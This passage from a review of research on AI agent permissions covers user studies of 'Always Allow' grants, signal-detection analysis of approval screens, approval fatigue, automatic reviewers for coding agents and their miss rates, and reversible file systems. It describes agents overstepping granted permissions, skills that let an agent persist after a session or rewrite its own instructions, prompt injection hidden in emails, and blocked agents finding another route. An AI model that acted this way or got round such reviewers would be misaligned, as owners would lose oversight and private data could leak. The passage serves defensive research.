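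After the tasks, the participants read four short scenarios in which an "Always Allow" permission had led to something the user didn't intend. Each scenario changed one thing: what the agent did, where it sent data, which files it reached or how sensitive the data was. For every scenario, most participants said they had not expected the outcome, and their median concern was 5 out of 5. This is the most direct evidence from agent users that a lasting permission allows more than people have in mind when they grant it.

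The evidence is still thin. Li and colleagues don't give the counts, so "most" could mean 9 people or 15. The question was "Did you expect this to happen?", and someone could know that a permission covered an action and still not expect the agent to take it. The participants had also just spent 40 minutes on tasks in which agents overstepped. That should have made the scenarios less surprising, but it also made it fairly obvious which answers the researchers wanted.

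Like Yan's categories, the scenarios dealt with permissions one at a time. An owner might be surprised that permission to open documents covers the tax returns, but the study didn't test whether the same owner would see that the assistant can also email those returns to a stranger. Most of the participants regularly used AI tools, so non-experts would probably be more surprised than they were, though a sample of 16 is too small to confirm that.

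### Decisions about add-ons

Installing an add-on skill is closer in timing to connecting a folder, because the user decides before the agent acts. *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (Wen, Chinn and Bai, 2026) describes a class exercise about this decision for 22 cybersecurity students at the University of Washington Tacoma.

The students examined three skills. Each was useful and contained harmless code, but its written instructions or settings gave the agent an extra power. One saved reminders about assignments by adding them to its own instructions, where they could change what the agent did in later sessions. Another, meant for routine tidying, let the agent act without asking first. The third kept the agent running after the user finished work. The students recommended approving, changing or rejecting each skill, then ran a security scanner and reconsidered.

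In class, students who found nothing wrong in the code tended to conclude that the skill was safe. They knew how to review software but didn't think to ask what the plain-English instructions would authorize. Some also needed help understanding the settings in front of them. One student had read the setting that keeps an agent running in the background but recognized its effect only when the scanner pointed it out. If cybersecurity students overlook the effect of a setting like this, an ordinary user is unlikely to do better with a permission screen.

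Eleven students answered surveys before and after the exercise. Their average confidence in deciding what should happen before someone installs a skill rose from 3.3 to 4.4 out of 5. Wen and colleagues did not collect the students' recommendations, so nobody knows whether their decisions improved too. In Yan's experiment, people felt in control whether or not they blocked much overreach. Each skill in the exercise also had only one extra power, and the students judged the skills separately.

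### Other studies of permission decisions

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) studied how people decide on an agent's permissions but did not test a summary. Participants imagined training a futuristic personal assistant and decided what data it could use. The 65 questions covered eight areas of life and 142 types of data. The study aimed to learn what influences these decisions so that software could predict them. Participants decided on particular types of data rather than on everything the assistant could do with them.

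*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) combined interviews and a survey of people who work in software. Participants understood agents mainly through what they could see the agents doing. When deciding on permissions, they considered whether an action was allowed, but also things such as whether they could undo it and work out afterwards what had happened. What an agent's permissions allow in combination is mostly invisible until the agent does it, so people who judge by what they see would tend to miss it. This is an inference from the study, which did not test it.

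*Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) showed people what an AI model could infer from their own phone data. Participants first rated how comfortable they would be sharing their calendar, contacts, photos and location with a social media company. They then gave an app access to their data and judged the accuracy of the model's inferences. After deleting the app, they rated their comfort again. This resembles the personal examples that worked well for Harkous and colleagues. But participants saw the inferences only after granting access, so the experiment measures how seeing them changes later attitudes, not whether a warning would change the decision to grant access. It also deals with what a company could learn, whereas an agent can also send, delete and buy things.

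*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for trying out different ways of involving users in an agent's permissions. According to the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab's *Security, Privacy, and Safety for Agentic AI Systems*, the work will appear at a security conference in May 2027. The researchers compared six designs in three scenarios, using three kinds of synthetic responder, or software that answers the prompts in a person's place, so the study provides no comparable data on this question.

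With these responders, user input could make the agent considerably more private and secure, but no design was best in every situation. Yan notes that one design in Janus turns a single decision into a broader standing rule, which did not always suit later cases. Simulations like this are a cheap way to find such problems before recruiting participants. They can show how a design would perform if users tired of prompts and approved everything, but not how soon real people would start doing so, or whether a clearer sentence on the screen would stop them.

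## How to measure whether a summary helps

A survey of which text people prefer can miss whether a summary helps them decide what to connect. An owner could like a summary of the assistant's permissions, remember that it mentioned tax returns, and still connect the whole documents folder. The survey would count that owner as a success, but not an owner who found the same text irritating and connected only the boiler papers.

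Users may like a summary, remember it, predict from it what the permissions allow, or make better decisions because of it. These are separate results, and each needs its own test.

### From liking to deciding

Ratings are easy to collect but can mislead. Yan asked participants how far they agreed that they clearly understood what each decision allowed or denied. A high rating shows that people felt they understood, but they can't report missing a consequence that never occurred to them. People who enjoy the material can also be overconfident. In *Explaining Too Much?* (2026), Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues had 559 people solve reasoning problems with an AI's answer alone, with its full reasoning, or with a summary of the reasoning. People did no better with the summary than with the answer alone. Their tendency to overestimate their performance was linked to how appealing they found the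 material, not to how much they trusted it.

Recall matters if the owner has to decide later, but someone can recite four permissions without seeing what they allow together. Even someone who correctly predicts what the agent can do may not make a good decision. Canfield et al. (2016), in *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions*, asked people whether emails were phishing and what they would do with them, and found that performance differed between the two tasks. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, warn more generally against using ratings or substitute tasks to evaluate explanations.

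Researchers need to know the right answer to score a permission decision. They could give participants an errand and specify which documents it requires. If the errand requires only the boiler guarantee, connecting the whole folder is a mistake. Other errands should require the whole folder, so that participants who always pick the smallest option also make mistakes.

When the right answer depends on personal taste, researchers can ask users afterwards. Yan showed people the actions that had gone ahead and let them mark each one "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". This method finds approvals that people regret, but not useful actions that they blocked.

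### Questions that test the combination

A good comprehension question is one that people get wrong if they consider each permission separately. These examples are for the household assistant:

| What the assistant can do | Question | Correct answer | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open documents and visit any web page, but not send messages | Could details from your passport scan reach a stranger? | Yes, inside a web address | "No, it can't send anything." |
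| Read email and send messages, but not open the documents folder | Could it send out your tax return? | Yes, if there is a copy in the mailbox | "No, it can't open documents." |
| Read email and use shopping websites, with no payment permission | Could it spend your money? | Yes, if it can reset a shop password by email and the shop has a saved card | "No, I never allowed payments." |
| Read email and open documents, but only reply to you in plain text | Could a stranger's email make it send out your lease? | No, it has no way to send anything | "Yes, strangers can influence it." |

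The last question is there because a frightening summary might simply teach people to answer "yes".

A stricter test is to ask participants whether the assistant could send their lease to a stranger under three sets of permissions: if it can only open documents, if it can only send messages, and if it can do both. The correct answers are no, no and yes, and a participant gets credit only for getting all three right. Anyone who gives the same answer every time fails, and someone guessing at random passes one time in eight.

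The questions should also avoid the summary's own example. If that example is tax returns going out by email, people can answer a question about tax returns from memory, so a question about the passport scan and a web address is a better test of whether they understood how the danger arises.

### Why one approval rate is not enough

Hossain and colleagues report the rates of both unsafe and legitimate approvals because a screen could lower unsafe approvals by making people refuse everything. With the Ledger, unsafe approvals were 31 points lower than with the ordinary prompt, while legitimate approvals were only 6 points lower.

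Approval rates started near 50% for unsafe requests and near 90% for legitimate ones, and a rate near 50% changes more easily. If people simply became more suspicious of every request, unsafe approvals would fall by more percentage points than legitimate ones. A larger fall in unsafe approvals is therefore not enough to show that people got much better at telling the requests apart.

Signal detection theory separates the two explanations. Suppose each request arouses some suspicion, and the reviewer refuses when suspicion passes a threshold. Unsafe requests arouse more suspicion on average, but some safe requests arouse as much as some unsafe ones. A better screen could widen the gap in suspicion between safe and unsafe requests, the reviewer could lower the threshold, or both could happen.

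Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the usual formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

For approvals, H is the share of unsafe requests that people refuse, and F is the share of legitimate requests they refuse. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Both d′ and c are calculated from z(H) and z(F). d′ measures how well people tell unsafe requests from legitimate ones, and is zero if they refuse both equally often. c is their threshold for refusing. It is zero when the threshold lies midway between the two kinds of request and positive when people are reluctant to refuse.

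With the ordinary prompt, people refused 54 of 120 unsafe requests (H = 0.45) and 10 of 120 legitimate ones (F = 0.083). The corresponding z values are −0.126 and −1.383, so d′ is 1.26 and c is 0.75. The same calculation for all four screens gives:

| Screen | Unsafe requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | Discrimination (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
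| Detailed prompt | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Ledger | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

Discrimination rose at each step, but most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from people becoming more willing to refuse. If discrimination had risen to 1.77 while the threshold for refusing stayed at 0.75, the unsafe approval rate would have fallen from 55% to about 45%. The lower threshold accounts for the remaining drop of about 20 points.

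The drop in threshold between the ordinary prompt and the Ledger is also more certain than the gain in discrimination. If we treat every decision as independent, the 95% interval is about 0.30 to 0.84 for the drop in threshold and roughly zero to 1.06 for the gain in discrimination. Between the log and the Ledger, the gain in discrimination is only 0.17, with an interval from −0.35 to 0.69.

These calculations pool everyone's decisions, as if one person had made all 240 for each screen. They don't account for differences between people or between scenarios, so the true intervals are probably wider. If some reviewers refuse readily and others rarely, pooling can also make discrimination look worse than it is for a typical person. The formulas also assume that suspicion varies equally for both kinds of request.

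Calculating d′ for each person would avoid some of this, but each person saw only six requests of each kind. Many would have refused all six or none, and z is infinite at 0% and 100%. The usual correction replaces 0% with 1/(2N), which is one in twelve for six requests, so a person's score would depend heavily on the correction.

A lower threshold isn't necessarily a fault. *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions* (Canfield and Fischhoff, 2018) found in its phishing analysis that changing people's bias brought a greater net benefit than improving their discrimination. But a designer should know whether a screen has changed users' bias or their discrimination, and accuracy alone won't show which. Benk and Miller had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme, with or without AI help. Overall accuracy was similar in every group, but people who got a recommendation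 accepted a theme on less evidence. Knowing more about the task improved discrimination and had no effect on the threshold. The Ledger screen gave no verdict, so a product that added one, such as "This breaks your restriction", would need a new test.

### When unsafe requests are rare

Half the requests in the Ledger experiment were unsafe. Suppose instead that an owner sees 1,000 requests, of which 10 are unsafe, and that the laboratory rates still hold:

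| | Ordinary prompt | Ledger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved, out of 10 | 5.5 | 2.4 | About 3 fewer |
| Legitimate requests refused, out of 990 | 82.5 | 140.3 | About 58 more |

The Ledger would stop about three more unsafe actions but would also cause 58 more needless refusals, or about 19 for each extra unsafe action stopped. That is worthwhile if the unsafe action would send a stranger the passport scan, but not if it would buy a $12 insurance policy. At the median decision times, the owner would also spend nearly five more hours on the 1,000 requests.

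Most refusals would be mistakes with either screen. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a paper on detecting phishing websites, gives the general formula. If *r* is the share of requests that are unsafe, then:

Share of refusals that are correct = H*r* / [H*r* + F(1 − *r*)]

For both screens, the result is about 5% when *r* is 0.01, compared with 84% in the experiment, where *r* was 0.5. The same problem affects software. One detector tested in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) gave 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of the agent's runs contained an attack.

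The laboratory rates might not hold outside the laboratory, however. People searching images miss a target more often when it is rare, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that people needed much more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. The shift in how much evidence they needed may be exaggerated, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects.

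If approvals work the same way, rare attacks would raise the threshold for refusing. If the threshold rose by 0.5 for the Ledger while discrimination stayed at 1.77, people would approve about 42% of unsafe requests instead of 24%, and refuse about 6% of legitimate ones instead of 14%.

The direction of the shift isn't certain, because it depends partly on feedback. In the image searches, the shift was larger when people learned after every decision whether they had been right, but an agent's owner seldom learns this. In some classification tasks without feedback, people shift the other way and count more borderline cases as the rare kind.

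Phishing is a closer comparison than X-rays. *A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021) describes an experiment in which Sawyer and Hancock gave 30 students emails to check, with attacks making up 1%, 5% or 20% of them. Detection was worst at 1%. Hossain and colleagues recommend varying the share of unsafe requests in future studies. Testing low rates would take participants a long time, since at a rate of 1% each would have to review 600 requests to see six unsafe ones.

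### How many people a test needs

The Ledger's advantage over the log was a fall in unsafe approvals from 32.5% to 24.2%. The usual way to plan a study that could confirm such a fall is to choose the chance of detecting it if it is real (commonly 80%) and the chance of a false positive if it isn't (commonly 5%). The number of unsafe decisions needed for each screen is then approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

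Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 7.85 comes from choosing 80% power and a 5% significance level. With rates of 39 of 120 and 29 of 120, n is about 455 unsafe decisions per screen. At six per person, that requires at least 76 people per screen, but the study had 20.

The figure of 76 is based on the assumption that one person's six decisions are independent. A standard correction is to multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of decisions per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With an illustrative ρ of 0.2, the sample would double to 152 people per screen.

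Detecting a larger effect takes far fewer people. For the fall from 55.0% with the ordinary prompt to 24.2% with the Ledger, the formula gives 36 decisions, or six people before the correction. The experiment was therefore large enough to show that the whole package reduced unsafe approvals, but not to show what the arrangement of the facts added.

Ruling out a loss of legitimate approvals is harder. Even if the log and the Ledger had the same true legitimate approval rate of 87.5%, a one-sided test would need about 540 legitimate decisions per screen to show that the Ledger lowers the rate by no more than five points. It would need more if the Ledger does lower the rate slightly.

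A test that shows people summaries as they grant permission might get only one realistic decision from each participant, because an owner connects the documents folder once. It would need about 455 people for each version of the summary to detect a fall of the same size.

### Confidence when people are wrong

Researchers also check calibration, or how well people's confidence matches their accuracy. Owners who know they are unsure can open the evidence or ask someone before deciding, while those who are confidently wrong will press "Allow".

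The confidence score in the Ledger study is a Brier score, the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who is 90% sure scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong. Better calibration and more correct decisions both lower the score. If everyone had stated a confidence equal to their group's accuracy (68.3% with the ordinary prompt and 80.8% with the Ledger), the scores would have been 0.216 and 0.155, close to the actual 0.210 and 0.143. Better accuracy could therefore explain about nine-tenths of the improvement.

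A more informative measure is how confident people are when they are wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) measured this with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, 12 employees of a technology company used the agent. One task was to work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong, most often because the agent had estimated a youth price it couldn't find. Only half of the people whose agent did this noticed.

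A second study tested three ways of summarizing what an agent had done. People correctly judged 57% of the agent's answers with a flowchart, 63% with a short text linked to evidence, and 77% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Their preferences followed the same order, with the checklist ranked first. But each format was tested on different tasks, and the checklist took the longest. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

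For the final study, the researchers built the checklist into a fuller screen and compared it with a version of the agent's normal display. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each screen. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Normal display | Checklist screen |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

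People found errors about 40 seconds faster, though the interval includes no difference. Accuracy barely changed. The reported averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each screen, and that the small gain came only from two fewer rejections of correct answers. The clearest change was that people felt surer about the wrong answers they accepted. With only 11 such cases per screen, the size of this effect is very uncertain (standardized difference 0.85, interval 0.01 to 1.88). Participants could also use the web, and many did the task themselves, which may have made accuracy more similar between the two screens.

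A summary that leaves owners quick but wrongly confident could be worse for them than a slow, confusing log, because people who read the log at least know they may have missed something.

### Tests with deliberately wrong summaries

The checklist screen showed a green check next to each requirement the agent had recorded as complete, even when the agent was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these checks contributed to the false confidence. The study didn't compare false checks with true ones, so it can't show how much they contributed.

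A direct test would include some deliberately wrong summaries, as Hossain and colleagues propose. In the invoice case, some participants could see a statement in the Ledger that an attachment contains only totals when it contains raw rows. Others would see a correct statement or just the log. If people approved the file more often with the false statement than with the log, the summary would have replaced their own checking. The test should also include false alarms, such as a summary that describes harmless totals as private data. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines *over-reliance* as accepting wrong advice and *under-reliance* as rejecting correct advice. A record of who opened the supporting evidence would show whether people caught the mistake by checking or by luck.

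Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran a similar test on AI answers to hard science and mathematics problems. They recruited high school graduates who could follow the explanations but were unlikely to solve the problems themselves. Each of five groups had 25 people. Everyone judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Their results imply these acceptance rates:

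| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 0.19 |
| A summary of the AI's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 0.32 |
| An argument that the answer was correct | 75% | 58% | 0.46 |
| The AI's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 0.58 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.54 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people distinguish correct from wrong answers. The d′ column doesn't quite support this, since the full reasoning did about as well. The difference was in people's threshold for accepting an answer. The full reasoning made them more willing to accept answers, right or wrong, whereas the arguments for and against made them accept fewer wrong ones. The groups were small, so neither result is firm.

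An approval screen could use the two-sided format: "The auditor is an approved recipient. The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." Nobody has tested this format on agent permissions.

Testing summaries on language models instead of people would be cheaper but could give the wrong answer. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), AI reviewers rejected correct work more often when they saw a detailed record with a claim that everything had been verified, whereas people in the experiment by Palod and colleagues became more accepting when they saw the AI's reasoning.

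### Habituation over weeks

The Ledger sessions lasted about 20 minutes, too short to show whether people would still read the statement a month later. Code review offers some longer-term evidence. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code over seven months. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months.

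This looks like declining attention, but the agents' code may have improved, which would make approving more of it sensible. Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality directly. Similarly, an owner who approves more of an assistant's requests each month might be careless or might have learned that the assistant is reliable.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same. But review time can be hard to interpret. In the code study, the median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because the code waited longer in a queue. For an approval prompt, software would have to record how long the owner had it open.

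Planting unsafe requests would be more informative. With the owner's consent, the software could show a request that breaks one of the owner's restrictions, and block the action whatever the owner chose. If the owner approved more of these requests over the weeks, better agents couldn't explain the rise, because every planted request breaks a restriction. The software would have to plant them sparingly, because frequent tests would make unsafe requests more common and keep the owner more alert than usual.

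## Repeated prompts and automatic review

A household assistant that asks before every message and file change might show several hundred prompts a month, nearly all for things the owner wants. Owners get used to pressing "Allow", which security researchers call approval fatigue, and even well-written prompts can't help once they stop reading them.

The main remedies are to explain each request better, ask less often, have software predict the user's answer, or give the decision to an automatic reviewer. Anthropic and OpenAI have built automatic reviewers into their coding agents, and Anthropic has tested its reviewer against more than a thousand people.

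### Approving by habit

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading. When Claude presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time, but they may do so because the plan is a poor way to do the job, even if it is safe.

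Many users get rid of the prompts. In June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

People also use automatic approval more as they gain experience. In another Anthropic study, cited in Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, new users let Claude Code approve everything in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they hadn't simply stopped supervising it. A programmer watching the screen can step in this way, but an owner who asks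 an assistant to arrange a boiler repair and goes to work won't see when to interrupt.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October 2026, Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests, then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the share who read requests carefully is probably lower than reported.

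The participants were practitioners who can read a command and usually know what it will do, so the household's owner would be at a disadvantage with the same prompts. But a request to send a message to a plumber is easier to judge than a line of code. Of the practitioners, 76.6% said they looked more closely when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected.

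### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Anthropic's experiment tested whether people notice a dangerous permission request. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study, using a test environment instead of their own projects. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

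Only 143 testers refused it (13.6%). The automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic's figures imply this breakdown:

| | Reviewer blocked the command | Reviewer allowed the command | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this test, having the human tester check the commands that the reviewer allowed would have stopped only six more, raising the total from 937 to 943.

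The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's results didn't change. The drop in the testers' refusals looks like fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomized when the command appeared, or how many testers saw it late. People who click quickly get through more prompts, which could account for part of the drop.

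Repetition within the session can't explain most of the failures, because about 83% of the testers who saw the command early approved it. They may have brought the habit from their ordinary work, or cared less because none of their own files were at risk. People did much better in Hossain and colleagues' invoice experiment, refusing 45% of unsafe requests even with an ordinary prompt. But they had come specifically to review requests, and half of the requests they saw were unsafe.

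The experiment also provides little evidence about whether better explanations would help, because the testers saw a command without a plain sentence about what it would do. A prompt such as "This will delete the only copy of the project" might have stopped more of them. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers and the reviewer refused in this study, so its results provide only half the data needed for a fair comparison.

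Anthropic sells Claude Code and promotes it for long tasks that run without supervision, so it benefits if people accept automatic review. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that asking people for approval every few steps doesn't make them safe. But Willison points out that 11% of the dangerous commands got past the reviewer. Willison wants more independent confirmation and would rather limit what an agent can reach.

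Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

All these figures come from coding, and the published results don't measure how well the reviewer judges other actions, such as sending an email to a landlord. But Anthropic is making automatic review the default in most Claude apps, including for people with no technical background. By November 12, it was also the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

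OpenAI has taken a similar approach. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that decides whether Codex may act outside its isolated environment. OpenAI found that sessions with this reviewer stopped for human approval about 200 times less often.

### What the automatic reviewer looks at

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the reviewer, a language model that read the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It didn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent couldn't talk it into approving something. It also didn't see the contents of the files and web pages the agent had read, which kept any hostile text in them away from it. A separate check scanned that material for prompt injection and warned the agent if it found any.

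This design prevents the reviewer from checking some actions. Suppose the household's owner asks the assistant to send the lease to the address in the landlord's latest email. The reviewer would receive the request and the address but not the email, so it couldn't verify that the address was the landlord's. It would be better able to detect that the assistant had opened a tax return before writing to a stranger, because both steps would appear among the tool calls.

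The reviewer first made a quick yes-or-no judgment that erred on the side of blocking. If it flagged an action, it reviewed the action again with more reasoning. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the full process blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, or about four in 1,000. When an action was blocked, the agent could often find another way to do the job.

The reviewer did less well on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, missing about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognized the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, if a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the reviewer might take this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

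Anthropic concluded that automatic review was a big improvement for people who had turned off permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approved every action. The August experiment suggests that few people are that careful. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

### Why the same reviewer missed 285 actions

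The reviewer looks much weaker in Li and colleagues' test of ConLeash. They replayed 50 sessions in which six developers had used a different coding agent, and the reviewer stopped only six of the 291 calls that went beyond what the developer had allowed.

So the reviewer stopped 89% of the bad actions in one test and 2% in the other. Both results can be right because the two tests counted different things as bad. Anthropic used commands that were dangerous in themselves. Li and colleagues counted any action outside the limits of an earlier approval, even if it did no harm. These examples from the household show the difference:

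| | The owner allowed it | The owner did not allow it |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless in most homes** | Opening the boiler guarantee | Opening a teenager's diary while looking for the guarantee |
| **Dangerous in itself** | Deleting 4,000 old photos at the owner's request | Sending the passport scan to a stranger |

The commands in Anthropic's experiment resemble the passport scan. Most of the 285 calls that the reviewer let through were more like the diary, because they performed an ordinary operation, such as writing a file, in a place the developer hadn't opened to the agent. The six it caught were plainly dangerous, such as a command to shut down programs by name. A reviewer that looks for danger will stop the passport scan but probably let the assistant open the diary. ConLeash would flag both, along with many harmless actions that the owner would have allowed.

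Anthropic designed its reviewer to consider consent. The reviewer treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. But it first compares an action with a list of dangers, such as destroying data or sending it outside, so an action that matches nothing on the list may go ahead without the reviewer checking for consent.

Neither test measured what users wanted. Li and colleagues labeled the 291 calls using the same definition of a boundary that ConLeash enforces, and they don't report whether the six developers objected to any of them. A user may want an agent to read a file in a neighboring folder if it needs that file to fix a bug.

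In their separate study of 16 people, 14 said they would use automatic review only for low-stakes tasks. The researchers also described a case in which the automatic reviewer classified an action as safe but ConLeash would have asked the user, and all 16 preferred ConLeash's decision. The participants had just spent most of an hour using ConLeash with one of its designers on the call, so this isn't strong evidence of what people in general would prefer.

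### Predicting the user's answer

Software could learn each person's limits. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people in the United States 20 questions each about whether an imaginary assistant could share particular data with a tool, such as a passport number with a travel booking service. They excluded two people for invalid responses. Participants could choose to always share, share but ask next time, refuse but ask next time, or never share. In a quarter of the questions, the assistant also requested data that the task didn't need.

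The researchers then built a predictor with two parts. A language model used a person's earlier choices, age range, education and attitudes to privacy. A second program found other people who had made similar choices and passed its most confident suggestions to the language model. Together they predicted 85.1% of the choices correctly.

This accuracy is less impressive than it looks because the test included only firm choices, "always" and "never", and 69% of those were "always". Software that shared everything would therefore have been right 69% of the time. Without data on a person's earlier choices, the predictor scored 66.9%, slightly worse than that. Its score rose to 77.7% with the answers from only one to four earlier requests. But even with the full history, it would have shared 15.2% of the data that people had said never to share.

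Leaving out the other choices also made the prediction task easier. When the assistant requested only data it needed, people gave a firm answer less than half the time. The rest of the time, they wanted the assistant to ask again, and a predictor that answered for them would override that choice.

A more cautious version of the predictor would decide only when its confidence was high, which was the case for 25.9% of requests. The predictor was right on 94.4% of those. The user would decide the rest, which would probably include many of the difficult requests, because accuracy was lowest for data on which people disagreed. Accuracy for payment details was only 59.1%, mostly because the predictor refused to share details that people were willing to share.

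The case for prediction is strong when preferences are stable. Many people made the same choice for everything in an area such as entertainment, and asking them again would waste their time. The owner of the household assistant shouldn't have to confirm every week that it may use the family's music preferences.

However, an accurate prediction can repeat a person's mistakes. Nearly all participants (97%) agreed at least once to share something the task didn't need. When they wrongly believed the data was necessary, they shared it 78% of the time. The study didn't test whether explaining a request would have changed these choices, so it's unclear whether people wanted to share the data or had misunderstood what the task required.

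Ordinary use would provide worse training data than the study did. Wu and colleagues reminded participants about privacy and warned them to be careful, but someone in a hurry may approve 50 requests without reading any. Salerno and colleagues caution that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish, and software shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference. A predictor trained on the choices of people who approve 97% of requests might learn mainly to approve.

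The predictor also decides about each kind of data separately. Someone may be willing to share travel dates with a booking service and a home address with a delivery company, but not to let one stranger have both. To limit the combination, the owner would still have to recognize the danger and tell the assistant about it.

### Making mistakes reversible

Another way to ask less often is to let the agent work and make its changes easy to undo. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Some described only a weakness, but 207 involved actual harm or a working attack. Among cases where the reports made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved permanent loss.

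The YoloFS system keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. The agent can see what each command did to the files and reverse it, so the user only has to respond to requests for sensitive files and do a final review. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual (99%) with fewer interruptions.

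This approach saves the user's attention for actions that can't be reversed. In the household, it would work well for deleted photos or a badly reorganized folder. It would help much less when the agent can both read private documents and send messages, because a passport number sent to a stranger can't be taken back. Secret leaks made up 17% of the harmful cases in the reports.

A final review also shows the user the results of many steps together, which a series of prompts doesn't. The owner could see that the assistant had copied three tax returns into a folder meant for the plumber. But users may read a long list of changes no more carefully than a prompt. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 people preferred to confirm intermediate steps instead of everything at the end, by which point one early mistake could have ruined the rest.

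People could instead review a plan before the agent starts. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, which suggests that they do engage with them. A plan can show the owner that the assistant intends to read the mailbox and contact three plumbers, but not what it will do if one of the emails contains hidden instructions.

### What only the user knows

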